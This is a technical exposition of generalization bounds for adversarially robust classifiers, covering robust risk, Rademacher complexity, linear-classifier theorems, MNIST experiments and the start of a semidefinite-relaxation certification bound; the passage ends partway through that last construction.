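# Generalization bounds for adversarially robust learning and their assumptions

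## What a robust generalization bound says

Adversarially robust learning is the branch of machine learning that studies classifiers under attack. A classifier is a function, fitted to labelled examples, that assigns a label to an input such as a photograph. An attacker changes the input slightly, often in a way that a person would not notice, so that the classifier assigns the wrong label. Training can make a classifier resist such changes on its training examples, but it may still fail on new ones. A robust generalization bound is a theorem that limits how much worse the classifier performs under attack on new examples than on its training examples, given stated conditions on the classifier, the data and the attack.

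*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image can make a deep network misclassify it, and that the same change can fool a second network trained on different data. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) measured the effect on logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST. MNIST is a standard collection of digit images, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.25 in whichever direction hurt the classifier most raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

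### The robust loss, the two risks and the gap

The perturbation set $B(x)$ contains every input that the attacker may substitute for $x$. Usually it is a ball of radius ε:

$$B(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_p\le \varepsilon\}.$$

With $p=\infty$, each coordinate may move by up to ε independently of the others, which is the attack on the 3s and 7s. Let $\ell(f(x),y)$ be the loss of classifier $f$ on input $x$ with true label $y$. The simplest choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The robust loss is the worst value within reach of the attacker,

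$$\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(f;x,y)=\max_{x'\in B(x)}\ell(f(x'),y).$$

The label $y$ stays put while $x$ moves, so the definition presupposes that no permitted change alters what the right answer is.

The robust risk is the average of this loss over the data distribution $D$, and the empirical robust risk is its average over the $n$ training examples:

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(f;x,y),\qquad \hat R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(f;x_i,y_i).$$

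The robust generalization gap is $R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)-\hat R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)$.

An example with one-dimensional inputs shows all of these. Let $x$ be spread evenly between −2 and 2, let the true label be + for positive $x$ and − otherwise, and let the classifier predict + exactly when $x>0$. Without an attacker it never errs. Now let the attacker shift each input by up to ε = 0.5, and suppose the training inputs are −1.6, −0.9, 0.7 and 1.8. The attacker can push 0.7 down to 0.2, which is still positive, and can't change the sign of the other three either, so the empirical robust risk is 0. Over the whole distribution, the attacker can cause an error whenever $x$ lies within 0.5 of zero, which has probability 0.25. The robust risk is therefore 0.25 and so is the robust gap, although the ordinary gap is 0. About a third of all samples of four ($0.75^4\approx 0.32$) contain no inputs in this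 vulnerable strip.

### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy is to make the empirical robust risk small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed training as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation. On a finite sample, with θ for the weights of the network, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{x_i'\in B(x_i)}\ \ell(f_\theta(x_i'),y_i).$$

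The inner maximisation finds the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the model against it. In practice, the algorithm alternates between the two. It first attacks each training example using projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a few steps in the direction that raises the loss and, after each step, moves the input back into $B(x_i)$ if it is outside. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the altered inputs, and repeats the process with new attacks.

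For a deep network, training solves neither the inner maximisation nor the outer minimisation exactly. The inner problem has many local maxima, and gradient steps find one of them. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which is good evidence that gradient attacks rarely fall far short of the maximum. They did not claim to rule out isolated points with a far higher loss. The empirical robust risk in a theorem uses the true maximum, so an estimate from PGD is either equal to it or too low. The inexact outer minimisation matters less, because a bound that covers every classifier in the class also covers a poorly optimised one.

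After successful adversarial training, a network can still be much less robust on new data than on its training data. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) reports that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, a network can reach about 96% robust accuracy on the training images but 47% on the test images.

### Gap bounds, risk bounds and certificates

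Three kinds of guarantee go by similar names, and it is easy to take one for another.

A gap bound limits $R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)-\hat R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)$, but does not by itself show whether the classifier is good. In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) used standard training to fit VGG-19, a 19-layer image network, to CIFAR-10 and then attacked it. Its robust error was 100% on both the training and test images, so the gap was zero even though the network had no robustness.

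A risk bound limits $R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)$ itself. Adding the empirical robust risk to a gap bound gives a risk bound. Subtracting it from a risk bound gives a gap bound, but the result can be weak when the risk bound uses the average of a surrogate loss, which is easier to work with and never smaller than the robust loss. If the surrogate averages 0.40 on the training set, the empirical robust risk is 0.10, and the remaining terms total 0.05, then the robust risk is at most 0.45 and the gap is at most 0.35. With unlimited data, the bound on the gap would fall only to 0.30, because the difference between the surrogate and robust losses does not shrink as $n$ grows.

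A certificate proves that a given classifier $f$ makes the same prediction at every point of $B(x)$ as it does at $x$. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) defines the pointwise robustness of $f$ at $x$ as the smallest radius at which robustness fails. For the threshold classifier above, the input 0.7 has pointwise robustness 0.7. Because a certificate for that input concerns only that input, it is valid for any data distribution but implies nothing about the next input. Yin and colleagues point out that analyses of certified defences usually focus on training error and give no generalization guarantee.

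Certificates combined with fresh test data give a tight risk bound. Suppose 10,000 test images were not used in training, and for 6,000 of them the prediction is correct and a certificate exists. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean, the robust risk is then at most 0.40 + 0.012 with 95% confidence. We can therefore evaluate a finished network without a generalization bound. Generalization bounds are meant to explain which properties of the model, the data and the training keep the gap small.

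### Rademacher complexity, by hand

The commonest route to a gap bound measures how easily a class of functions can fit pure noise. Take a class $G$ of functions of a labelled example $z=(x,y)$ and a sample $S$ of $n$ examples. Toss a fair coin for each example to get signs $\sigma_i=\pm1$, and let the class pick whichever function correlates best with the signs. The average result is the Rademacher complexity:

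$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(G)=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{g\in G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(z_i)\Big].$$

When $G$ consists of the robust losses of all classifiers in a class $F$, this is the adversarial Rademacher complexity.

Two classifiers illustrate the calculation, with the same four training inputs and ε = 0.5. The first predicts + above 0, and the second predicts + above 0.5. The first has robust losses (0, 0, 0, 0). The second has a robust loss of 1 only at 0.7, which the attacker can push below 0.5, so its losses are (0, 0, 1, 0). The signed sums are 0 and $\sigma_3$. The larger sum is 1 when the third coin gives +1 and 0 when it gives −1, so its average is ½. Dividing by $n=4$ gives a complexity of ⅛.

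Without the attacker, both classifiers label all four points correctly, so their loss vectors are the same and the complexity is 0. The attack raises the complexity by making the loss vectors differ, which lets the classifiers fit noise. But a stronger attack does not always raise it further. With ε = 3, the attacker makes both classifiers wrong on every point, so both loss vectors are (1, 1, 1, 1) and the complexity returns to 0. The VGG-19 case is a larger example of the same effect.

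On larger samples, a class of two classifiers whose zero-one losses differ on every example has a complexity of about $0.4/\sqrt n$, or 0.004 for 10,000 examples. A class that can produce every pattern of zero-one losses has a complexity of ½ at any sample size, because some classifier in it has loss 1 exactly on the examples where the coin came up +1.

### The theorem and its robust corollary

For a loss between 0 and 1 and any δ between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, for all $f$ in $F$ at once:

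$$R(f)\ \le\ \hat R(f)+2\,\mathrm{Rad}_S(\ell\circ F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $R$ and $\hat R$ are the ordinary risk and empirical risk, and $\ell\circ F$ is the class of losses. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) proved bounds of this type in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, using a slightly different definition of complexity. The constants above come from the textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension*. The last term grows as the confidence level 1 − δ increases, and is 0.018 for δ = 0.05 and 50,000 examples.

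The proof is short. Call the largest gap in the class Φ.

1. Replacing one training example changes Φ by at most $1/n$. McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to functions that no single argument can move far, then keeps Φ close to its mean.
2. To bound the mean, write the risk as the expected average loss on a second, imaginary sample. Taking that expectation outside the supremum can only increase the result.
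3. The real and the imaginary sample have the same distribution, so swapping their $i$-th members changes nothing on average. Random swaps are the same thing as random signs $\sigma_i$ in front of the differences.
4. Splitting the supremum into one part per sample gives two Rademacher averages, hence the factor 2.
5. McDiarmid's inequality once more replaces the average complexity by the complexity on the sample in hand. The confidence term grows from one square root to three.

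None of these steps looks inside the loss, as Sutherland (2024), in *Rademacher Complexity*, remarks at the end of the same argument. The proof uses independent examples and values between 0 and 1. The robust loss is also a function of $(x,y)$ with values between 0 and 1, so Yin and colleagues could state the robust version as a direct corollary:

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)\ \le\ \hat R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)+2\,\mathrm{Rad}_S(\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}\circ F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

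(For losses between 0 and $C$ the confidence term gains a factor $C$. Yin and colleagues also print that factor in front of the complexity, where the textbook proof does not need it.)

The data in the theorem are the original examples, and the maximisation is part of the function applied to them. The argument therefore works even though the altered inputs are not independent draws, since they depend on $f$, which depends on the whole sample. It would break only if the attacker's options at one example depended on the other examples.

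Subtracting $\hat R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)$ from both sides gives a bound on the generalization gap, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) applies the theorem in that form to squared robust losses between 0 and 4. The complexity term must still be computed, and an adversary makes this harder. In ordinary learning theory, if the loss changes at most $K$ times as fast as the score $f(x)$, a contraction lemma bounds the complexity of the loss by $K$ times that of the scores. For linear scores, that complexity can then be bounded in a few lines. With an adversary, the same lemma leaves the class of worst-case scores $\min_{x'\in B(x)} y f(x')$, where the minimising $x'$ depends on $f$. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difficulty with deep networks to this dependence, since the standard layer-by-layer arguments need inputs that stay fixed while the weights vary.

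### Margins, the ramp loss and vacuous bounds

The contraction lemma needs a loss without jumps, and the zero-one loss jumps. The usual way round is the margin. For two classes with labels ±1 the margin is $yf(x)$, positive when the prediction is right and large when it is right by a wide distance. For more classes it is the score of the correct class minus the best score among the others. The ramp loss with width γ > 0 is

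$$\phi_\gamma(t)=\begin{cases}1 & t\le 0\\ 1-t/\gamma & 0<t<\gamma\\ 0 & t\ge\gamma.\end{cases}$$

The ramp loss is at least the zero-one loss and at most the loss that equals 1 when the margin is at most γ and 0 otherwise. Its slope is at most $1/\gamma$. Applying the robust corollary to the ramp loss gives the robust margin bound: the probability that an attack succeeds on a new example is at most the fraction of training examples whose worst-case margin is at most γ, plus twice the complexity of the robust ramp losses, plus the same confidence term.

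For the first threshold classifier, with score $f(x)=x$, the worst-case margin is $|x|-0.5$. The four training points have worst-case margins 1.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 1.3. With γ = 1, their ramp losses are 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 0, which average 0.35. This average lies between the empirical robust error, 0, and the fraction of margins below γ, 0.5. A larger γ flattens the ramp and lowers the complexity bound, but gives more training points a nonzero loss. Multiplying every score by ten would raise all the margins tenfold without changing any predictions, which is why margin bounds for networks depend on the size of the weights relative to γ.

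A bound is vacuous when it exceeds the largest value the quantity could take. For the four-point sample and the two-threshold class, with zero-one loss and δ = 0.05, the corollary bounds the robust error rate by 0 + 0.25 + 2.04 = 2.29. This bound is true but useless, since no error rate exceeds 1. More data would fix it, but would not readily fix a bound that is vacuous because of its complexity term, as with the norm-based bounds for the VGG networks of Xiao and colleagues, which exceed $10^9$.

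### Where the assumptions enter

The robust corollary assumes little, but turning it into a number brings in conditions at several places.

- The model class $F$ must be fixed before the sample arrives. Xiao and colleagues, for instance, take fully connected networks of given depth and width whose activation functions have limited slope.
- Most computable bounds also limit some norm of the weights. Xiao and colleagues insert the norms of the trained network afterwards. Strictly, the limits (and γ) belong to the statement before training; the standard repair is to prove the bound for a whole grid of values and divide δ among them, at a small cost.
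- The attack enters through $B(x)$. A result for finitely many permitted changes per input does not cover a ball, and a result for one attack algorithm does not cover a stronger attacker. The perturbation set on the test data must also be the one in the theorem.
- The training and test examples must be independent draws from the same distribution. Norm-based bounds add a limit on the size of the inputs, and some results go much further and specify the distribution itself.
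- The training algorithm does not appear at all, because the guarantee is one of uniform convergence and holds for every $f$ in $F$ together. The price is that the worst classifier in the class sets the bound, even if training would never find it, and for some classes uniform convergence fails although another learning rule succeeds. Stability and PAC-Bayes bounds bring the algorithm or its output back in, and need assumptions about them in return.

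## Linear classifiers, where the worst attack has a formula

Computing a number from the robust corollary requires handling the worst-case score $\min_{x'\in B(x)}yf(x')$, and the minimising input changes with the classifier. For a linear classifier, this minimum has a closed form, which determines the complexity of the worst-case scores to within a factor of 2.5.

### The robust margin

A linear classifier with weight vector $w$ gives the input $x$ the score $\langle w,x\rangle=\sum_j w_jx_j$ and predicts the sign of the score. Suppose the attacker may move each coordinate by up to ε. Adding δ to $x$ changes the margin $y\langle w,x\rangle$ by $\sum_j y\,w_j\delta_j$. Each term involves only one coordinate, so the attacker can make all of them as negative as possible at once, with $\delta_j=-\varepsilon$ where $yw_j$ is positive and $\delta_j=+\varepsilon$ where it is negative. Coordinate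 $j$ then costs the classifier $\varepsilon|w_j|$, and the robust margin is

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}y\langle w,x'\rangle \;=\; y\langle w,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_1,\qquad \|w\|_1=\sum_j|w_j|.$$

For $w=(2,-1,0.5)$, $x=(1,0.5,1)$, $y=+1$ and ε = 0.5, the ordinary margin is 2 and $\|w\|_1=3.5$, so the robust margin is 2 − 1.75 = 0.25. The attacker reaches it at $x'=(0.5,1,0.5)$.

The best δ depends on the weights and the label but not on $x$, so one pattern of changes is optimal against every positive example, and its reverse is optimal against every negative one. Goodfellow and colleagues used this attack on the 3s and 7s.

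For other attack norms, only the exponent changes. From here on, $r$ is the exponent of the attack norm, while $p$ and $q$ belong to the limit on the weights. Hölder's inequality gives $|\langle w,\delta\rangle|\le\|w\|_{r^*}\|\delta\|_r$ when $1/r+1/r^*=1$, and some δ always attains equality. The robust margin under an ℓr attack is therefore $y\langle w,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_{r^*}$, where $\|\cdot\|_{r^*}$ is the dual of the attack norm. An ℓ2 attacker moves $x$ straight towards the decision boundary, which reduces the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. An ℓ1 attacker has a limit on the total change and puts all of it on the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, which reduces the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_\infty$. In the example, the robust margins would be 0.85 and 1, respectively.

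Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, built the attack into the classifier instead of the loss. Their supremum transform replaces $f$ with a function Ψf(x, y) that returns the lowest score the attacker can cause if $y=+1$ and the highest if $y=-1$. With two classes and a loss that never rises as the margin grows, the ordinary loss of Ψf equals the robust loss of $f$. This holds for any $f$, but usually nobody can compute Ψf. For a linear classifier, though, it is $\langle w,x\rangle-y\varepsilon\|w\|_{r^*}$, plus any intercept.

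In the multiclass case, the transform gives only an upper bound on the robust loss, because Khim and Loh transform each class's score separately, as if the attacker could choose a different δ for each class. Suppose the correct class has weights (1, 1) and the only other class has weights (1, 0). Under an ℓ∞ attack, separate changes would lower the correct class's score by 2ε and raise the other's by ε, reducing the margin by 3ε. But a real attacker must use the same δ for both classes. That δ affects the margin only through the difference of the weight vectors, (0, 1), so it can reduce the margin by at most ε. Yin and colleagues use this difference, so their multiclass robust margin is exact.

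The formula also removes the inner maximisation from adversarial training. With the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-\text{margin})$, training minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\max\{0,\;1-y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle+\varepsilon\|w\|_{r^*}\}.$$

Khim and Loh note that this problem is convex, so standard methods can solve it to any accuracy. Results on training and test data can therefore be compared in the linear case without a weak attack or incomplete optimisation distorting the comparison.

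### The theorem of Yin and colleagues

Let $F_p$ be the class of linear classifiers with $\|w\|_p\le W$, and let $\tilde F_p$ be the class of their robust margins under an ℓ∞ attack. By the contraction lemma, the complexity of the robust ramp losses is at most $1/\gamma$ times that of $\tilde F_p$. Without an attacker the complexity of the scores, or natural complexity, is

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(F_p)=\frac Wn\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_ix_i\Big\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

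Yin and colleagues prove that, for some constant $c$ between 0 and 1 that does not depend on the problem,

$$\max\Big\{\mathrm{Rad}_S(F_p),\;c\,\varepsilon W\frac{d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}\Big\}\;\le\;\mathrm{Rad}_S(\tilde F_p)\;\le\;\mathrm{Rad}_S(F_p)+\varepsilon W\frac{d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}.$$

The extra term, the attack term, arises because the attack subtracts the same amount, $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, from the margin of every example. This gives the class only one new way to fit noise, a constant shift. A constant shift helps fit random signs only when one sign outnumbers the other, and the typical surplus among $n$ coin tosses is about $\sqrt n$, or $1/\sqrt n$ per example. The attack term is this per-example surplus times the largest possible shift. Among vectors with $\|w\|_p\le W$, the largest ℓ1 norm is $\|w\|_1=Wd^{1/q}$, reached when the weight is spread evenly over all coordinates.

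The proof follows the same idea. Write $u=\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_iy_ix_i$ and $v=\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i$. Inserting the formula for the robust margin gives

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(\tilde F_p)=\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_{\|w\|_p\le W}\big[\langle w,u\rangle-\varepsilon v\|w\|_1\big].$$

1. For the upper bound, split the supremum into one for $\langle w,u\rangle$ and one for $-\varepsilon v\|w\|_1$. The average of $\sup\langle w,u\rangle$ is the natural complexity, because $\sigma_iy_i$ is a fair coin just as $\sigma_i$ is.
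2. When $v$ is positive, the best choice for $-\varepsilon v\|w\|_1$ is $w=0$. When $v$ is negative, it is the vector with the largest ℓ1 norm. The average is $\frac12\varepsilon Wd^{1/q}\,\mathbb E|v|$, and $\mathbb E|v|\le1/\sqrt n$.
3. For the lower bound, reverse all the coins. This changes the signs of $u$ and $v$ but not the average. Replacing $w$ by $-w$ then restores the sign of $\langle w,u\rangle$, so the complexity also equals the average of $\sup[\langle w,u\rangle+\varepsilon v\|w\|_1]$. In the mean of the two expressions the attack parts cancel, which leaves at least the natural complexity.
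4. Using the reversed coins with and without the replacement of $w$, and taking the mean again, cancels $\langle w,u\rangle$ instead. At least $\frac12\varepsilon Wd^{1/q}\,\mathbb E|v|$ remains, and Khintchine's inequality gives $\mathbb E|v|\ge1/\sqrt{2n}$.

This argument comes from Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*. The proof by Yin and colleagues assumes that the best $w$ makes full use of every coordinate, with the same signs as $u$. When $v$ is large and positive, the best weight on a coordinate can be zero, so the proof's lower-bound argument is incomplete, although the result is correct.

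Awasthi and colleagues also halve the attack term, as in step 2, and extend the theorem to every ℓr attack:

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(\tilde F_p)\le\mathrm{Rad}_S(F_p)+\frac{\varepsilon W}{2\sqrt n}\max\big(d^{\,1-1/r-1/p},\,1\big).$$

Their lower bound is the larger of the natural complexity and the same attack term divided by $\sqrt2$.

Yin and colleagues conclude from the lower bound that uniform convergence is at least as hard with an attacker as without one. This is true for the robust margins, but it can fail for a loss that levels off. In the previous section, the complexity of the two threshold classifiers returned to zero once the attacker could defeat both everywhere. The contraction lemma transfers only upper bounds from margins to losses, so the theorem does not prove that the robust generalization gap of a linear classifier must grow with $d$.

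### Where the dimension factor goes

For $p=1$ we have $q=\infty$ and $d^{1/q}=1$, so the attack term no longer depends on $d$. The limit on the weights then applies directly to $\|w\|_1$, the quantity that an ℓ∞ attacker exploits. With $p=2$, a vector within the limit can still have an ℓ1 norm of $\sqrt d\,W$. In Awasthi and colleagues' version, which covers ℓr attacks, the dimension factor is absent exactly when $1/r+1/p\ge1$. An ℓ2 limit on the weights is therefore enough to remove the factor for an ℓ2 attack.

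Khim and Loh's bound for linear classifiers contains no $d$ at all. They assume $\|x_i\|_2\le R$, $\|w\|_2\le M_2$ and also $\|w\|_{r^*}\le M_*$, and obtain

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(\tilde F)\le\frac{M_2R}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\varepsilon M_*}{2\sqrt n}.$$

The bound can depend on the dimension $d$ through $M_*$. If we know only that $\|w\|_2\le M_2$, we must allow for $M_*=\sqrt d\,M_2$ under an ℓ∞ attack, which gives the same attack term as Awasthi and colleagues' bound. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound of this form for general attack norms, including norms that let the attacker move some features further than others. Its attack term is $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt n)$ times the largest dual norm of any weight vector in the class, so whether $d$ appears depends on what we assume about that norm.

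Some dependence on dimension remains even when the ℓ1 norm is limited, because the standard bound on the natural complexity for $p=1$ contains a factor $\sqrt{2\ln(2d)}$, which is about 4.2 for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels.

### A worked example

CIFAR-10 has $d=3072$ input dimensions and $n=50{,}000$ training images. Suppose the attack radius is ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.031, a common choice for these images, the root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5, and $\|w\|_2\le W$.

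A typical image then has Euclidean norm $0.5\sqrt{3072}\approx27.7$. The natural complexity is at most $27.7\,W/\sqrt{50{,}000}$, about $0.124W$. Yin and colleagues' attack term is $0.031\times55.4\,W/\sqrt{50{,}000}$, about $0.008W$, and the halved version is about $0.004W$. The attack raises the complexity bound by 6%, or by 3% with the halved term.

The increase is small because $\sqrt d$ appears in both terms. In the attack term it is in plain view, while in the natural term it is part of the image norm. Dividing one by the other cancels $d$, $n$ and $W$ and leaves

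$$\frac{\text{attack term}}{\text{natural term}}=\frac{\varepsilon}{\text{root-mean-square pixel value}}\approx0.063.$$

Higher-resolution images with the same typical pixel values would have the same ratio. On MNIST, where the root-mean-square pixel value is about a third, an attack with ε = 0.25 gives a ratio of about 0.75, so the attack term matters much more.

This arithmetic counts against the idea that dimension explains the robust generalization gap. Yin and colleagues correctly describe the natural bound as having no explicit dependence on $d$ and the adversarial bound as having a factor of $\sqrt d$. But the difference is large only if the norm of the inputs stays fixed while $d$ grows, and the norm of an image usually grows with the number of pixels. A 6% increase in a complexity bound could not account for the robust gap of the CIFAR-10 network in the previous section, even if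 that network were linear. In their lower bound for deep networks, the $\sqrt d$ also appears alongside the image norm. Still, for some distributions, including some Gaussian ones, robust learning provably needs more data in higher dimensions.

The attacker can weaken the bound far more by shrinking the margin. Suppose that $w$ has norm $W$ and entries of equal magnitude, and that every training example has an ordinary margin of $2W$. The attack subtracts $\varepsilon\|w\|_1\approx1.74W$, which leaves $0.26W$. If the ramp width $\gamma$ equals the margin in each case, the training loss is zero. The complexity term $2\,\mathrm{Rad}/\gamma$ is then 2 × 0.124/2 ≈ 0.12 without the attacker and 2 × 0.128/0.26 ≈ 0.98 with the attacker, which makes the bound nearly vacuous. Nearly all of this eightfold increase comes from the smaller $\gamma$. The subtracted amount scales with $\sqrt d$, but the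 ordinary margin can too, again because the image norm grows with $d$.

The multiclass theorem of Yin and colleagues has the same two terms, but for $K$ classes of equal size both gain a factor of $K^{3/2}$, which is about 32 for ten classes.

### The MNIST experiments

Yin and colleagues used ten-class linear classifiers on MNIST to test the predictions that penalizing the ℓ1 norm reduces the robust gap and that a higher dimension increases it. They trained on only 1,000 randomly chosen images to make the gap easier to see, and computed the attacks analytically.

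To test the penalty, they added λ times the sum of the absolute weights to the robust cross-entropy loss, then ran each combination of ε and λ ten times with fresh training samples. The robust gap shrank as λ increased. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for ℓ1 in particular, because a tighter limit in any norm lowers the bound and they tested no other penalty. A large enough λ would also close the gap by driving all the weights to zero, which would make the classifier useless.

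To test the effect of dimension, they set λ = 0 and made two more versions of the data. In the 196-pixel version, each block of four pixels with values $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ becomes one pixel with value $\sqrt{a^2+b^2+c^2+d^2}$. In the 3136-pixel version, each pixel with value $a$ becomes four pixels with value $a/2$. Every image keeps its Euclidean norm, so the natural term stays about the same, while the attack term doubles with each fourfold increase in dimension. The measured gap also grew with dimension.

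Keeping the norm equal is a fair way to test the theorem, but it also makes the attack stronger relative to the pixels. Consider a classifier with weight $w$ on one of the original 784 pixels. On the enlarged image it gets the same score by putting $w/2$ on each of the four copies. The absolute weights on the four copies add up to $2|w|$, and no other choice with the same score has a smaller total. For the best such classifier, the robust margin on the enlarged images is

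$$y\langle w,x\rangle-2\varepsilon\|w\|_1,$$

which is the robust margin on the original images under an attack of radius 2ε. Robust training with 3136 pixels and radius ε is therefore the same problem as robust training with 784 pixels and radius 2ε. The enlarged images contain no new information, and their larger gap is what a doubled attack on ordinary MNIST would produce. To test dimension on its own, one would have to hold the ratio of ε to the typical pixel value fixed.

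### Which norm to limit

Because of the dimension factor, Yin and colleagues and Awasthi and colleagues recommend keeping the ℓ1 norm of the weights small against ℓ∞ attacks. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) object that $W$ changes with the norm. A limit of 1 on the ℓ1 norm is much stricter than a limit of 1 on the ℓ2 norm, and may exclude every good classifier. They therefore fix a target vector $w^\star$ that labels all the data correctly even under attack, and set the limit to $\|w^\star\|_1$ or $\|w^\star\|_2$.

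In the worked example this can reverse the recommendation. If $w^\star$ has ℓ2 norm $W$ and entries of equal magnitude in all 3072 coordinates, its ℓ1 norm is 55.4W. The attack term is 0.004W with either limit, but the bound on the natural complexity is 0.52W with the ℓ1 limit and 0.124W with the ℓ2 limit. If $w^\star$ instead has only ten nonzero entries, all of equal magnitude, its ℓ1 norm is 3.2W. The ℓ1 limit then gives a natural term of 0.03W and an attack term of 0.0002W, both much smaller than with the ℓ2 limit.

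Tsilivis and colleagues work out four cases for an ℓ∞ attack. The table shows how the bounds scale when the nonzero entries are of order 1, omitting the common factor $1/\sqrt n$. A dense vector has mostly nonzero entries, and a sparse vector has only $k$ nonzero entries.

| Target weights | Inputs | Bound with ℓ1 limit | Bound with ℓ2 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| dense | dense | $d\sqrt{\log d}+\varepsilon d$ | $d+\varepsilon d$ |
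| sparse | dense | $k\sqrt{\log d}+\varepsilon k$ | $\sqrt{kd}+\varepsilon\sqrt{kd}$ |
| dense | sparse | $d\sqrt{\log d}+\varepsilon d$ | $\sqrt{kd}+\varepsilon d$ |
| sparse | sparse | $k\sqrt{\log d}+\varepsilon k$ | $k+\varepsilon\sqrt{kd}$ |

The ℓ2 limit has a larger attack term than the ℓ1 limit only when the target is sparse. This difference is easiest to see when the inputs are also sparse, because the two bounds are then close at ε = 0 and separate as ε grows.

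Their simulations agree with only part of the table. They compared robust training by gradient descent, which on separable data tends towards the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm, with coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time and tends towards the smallest ℓ1 norm. With four nonzero target weights and dense inputs, coordinate descent had the smaller gap without an attack, and the difference grew under attack, which is consistent with the bounds. With dense targets and dense inputs, the two algorithms had similar gaps without an attack. But under attack with few training examples, the gap of coordinate descent was more than 20 percentage points smaller, which the bounds do not predict. Choosing between methods by comparing their upper bounds is risky because one bound may be much looser than the other.

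Vilucchio and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the errors themselves, in the limit where $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion. They assume Gaussian inputs and labels from a linear rule, possibly with noise. With as many examples as dimensions, the best exponent for the weight penalty falls smoothly from 2 to 1 as an ℓ∞ attack grows stronger. The ℓ1 penalty beats the ℓ2 penalty when ε is large and data are scarce. Its advantage comes from the boundary error, the probability that the classifier is right on the original input and wrong under attack. As the number of examples per dimension falls towards zero, this error vanishes with the ℓ1 penalty but not with the ℓ2 or ℓ3 penalty.

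## The semidefinite-relaxation bound for networks with one hidden layer

Against a linear classifier, the attacker can choose the best change to each coordinate separately. A single hidden layer removes this simplification. A network with one hidden layer of $m$ units gives class $k$ the score

$$f_k(x)=\langle w_{2,k},\,\rho(W_1x)\rangle,\qquad \rho(z)=\max(z,0).$$

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) ρ acts on each coordinate of $W_1x$ separately. If $a_j$ is row $j$ of $W_1$, hidden unit $j$ outputs $\langle a_j,x\rangle$ when this number is positive (the unit is on) and 0 otherwise (the unit is off).

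### Why the worst attack is hard to find

If an attack doesn't switch any units on or off, the network stays linear and the formula for linear classifiers gives the worst attack. But an attack can switch units, and $m$ units have up to $2^m$ on/off patterns.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows the difficulty. Let

$$g(x)=\rho(x_1+x_2)+\rho(x_1-x_2)-1.1$$

be the wrong class's score minus the right class's, so that an attack succeeds if it makes $g$ positive. At $x=(-0.1,\,0)$ both units are off and $g=-1.1$. The gradient there is zero, so an attack that follows the gradient has nowhere to go. Yet with ε = 0.5 the attacker can move to $(0.4,\,0.5)$, which switches one unit on and raises $g$ to −0.2. No attack does better, because $g$ is convex and its maximum over a square must lie at one of the four corners. With $d$ inputs there are $2^d$ corners, and once some second-layer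 weights are negative, the maximum need not be at a corner at all.

Exact certification is NP-hard in general, and most exact methods take time exponential in the number of neurons in the worst case (Zhang, 2020, *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*). Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, reported that exact methods at the time could take several hours on one example for a network with a few hundred hidden units. They replaced the exact maximum with an upper bound that is easier to compute.

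### Building the relaxation

The vector $v=w_{2,y'}-w_{2,y}$ is the difference between the second-layer weights of a wrong class $y'$ and the right class $y$, and $g$ is the difference between the two classes' scores. The construction has four steps, and each can only raise the limit.

**From the attack to the gradient.** The change in $g$ between $x$ and $x'$ is the average, along the line joining them, of $\langle\nabla g,\,x'-x\rangle$. Every point of that line lies in $B(x)$, so by Hölder's inequality

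$$g(x')\le g(x)+\varepsilon\max_{\tilde x\in B(x)}\|\nabla g(\tilde x)\|_1.$$

In the example, the largest gradient norm in the square is 2, so the limit is −1.1 + 0.5 × 2 = −0.1. This is still negative, which proves that no attack succeeds.

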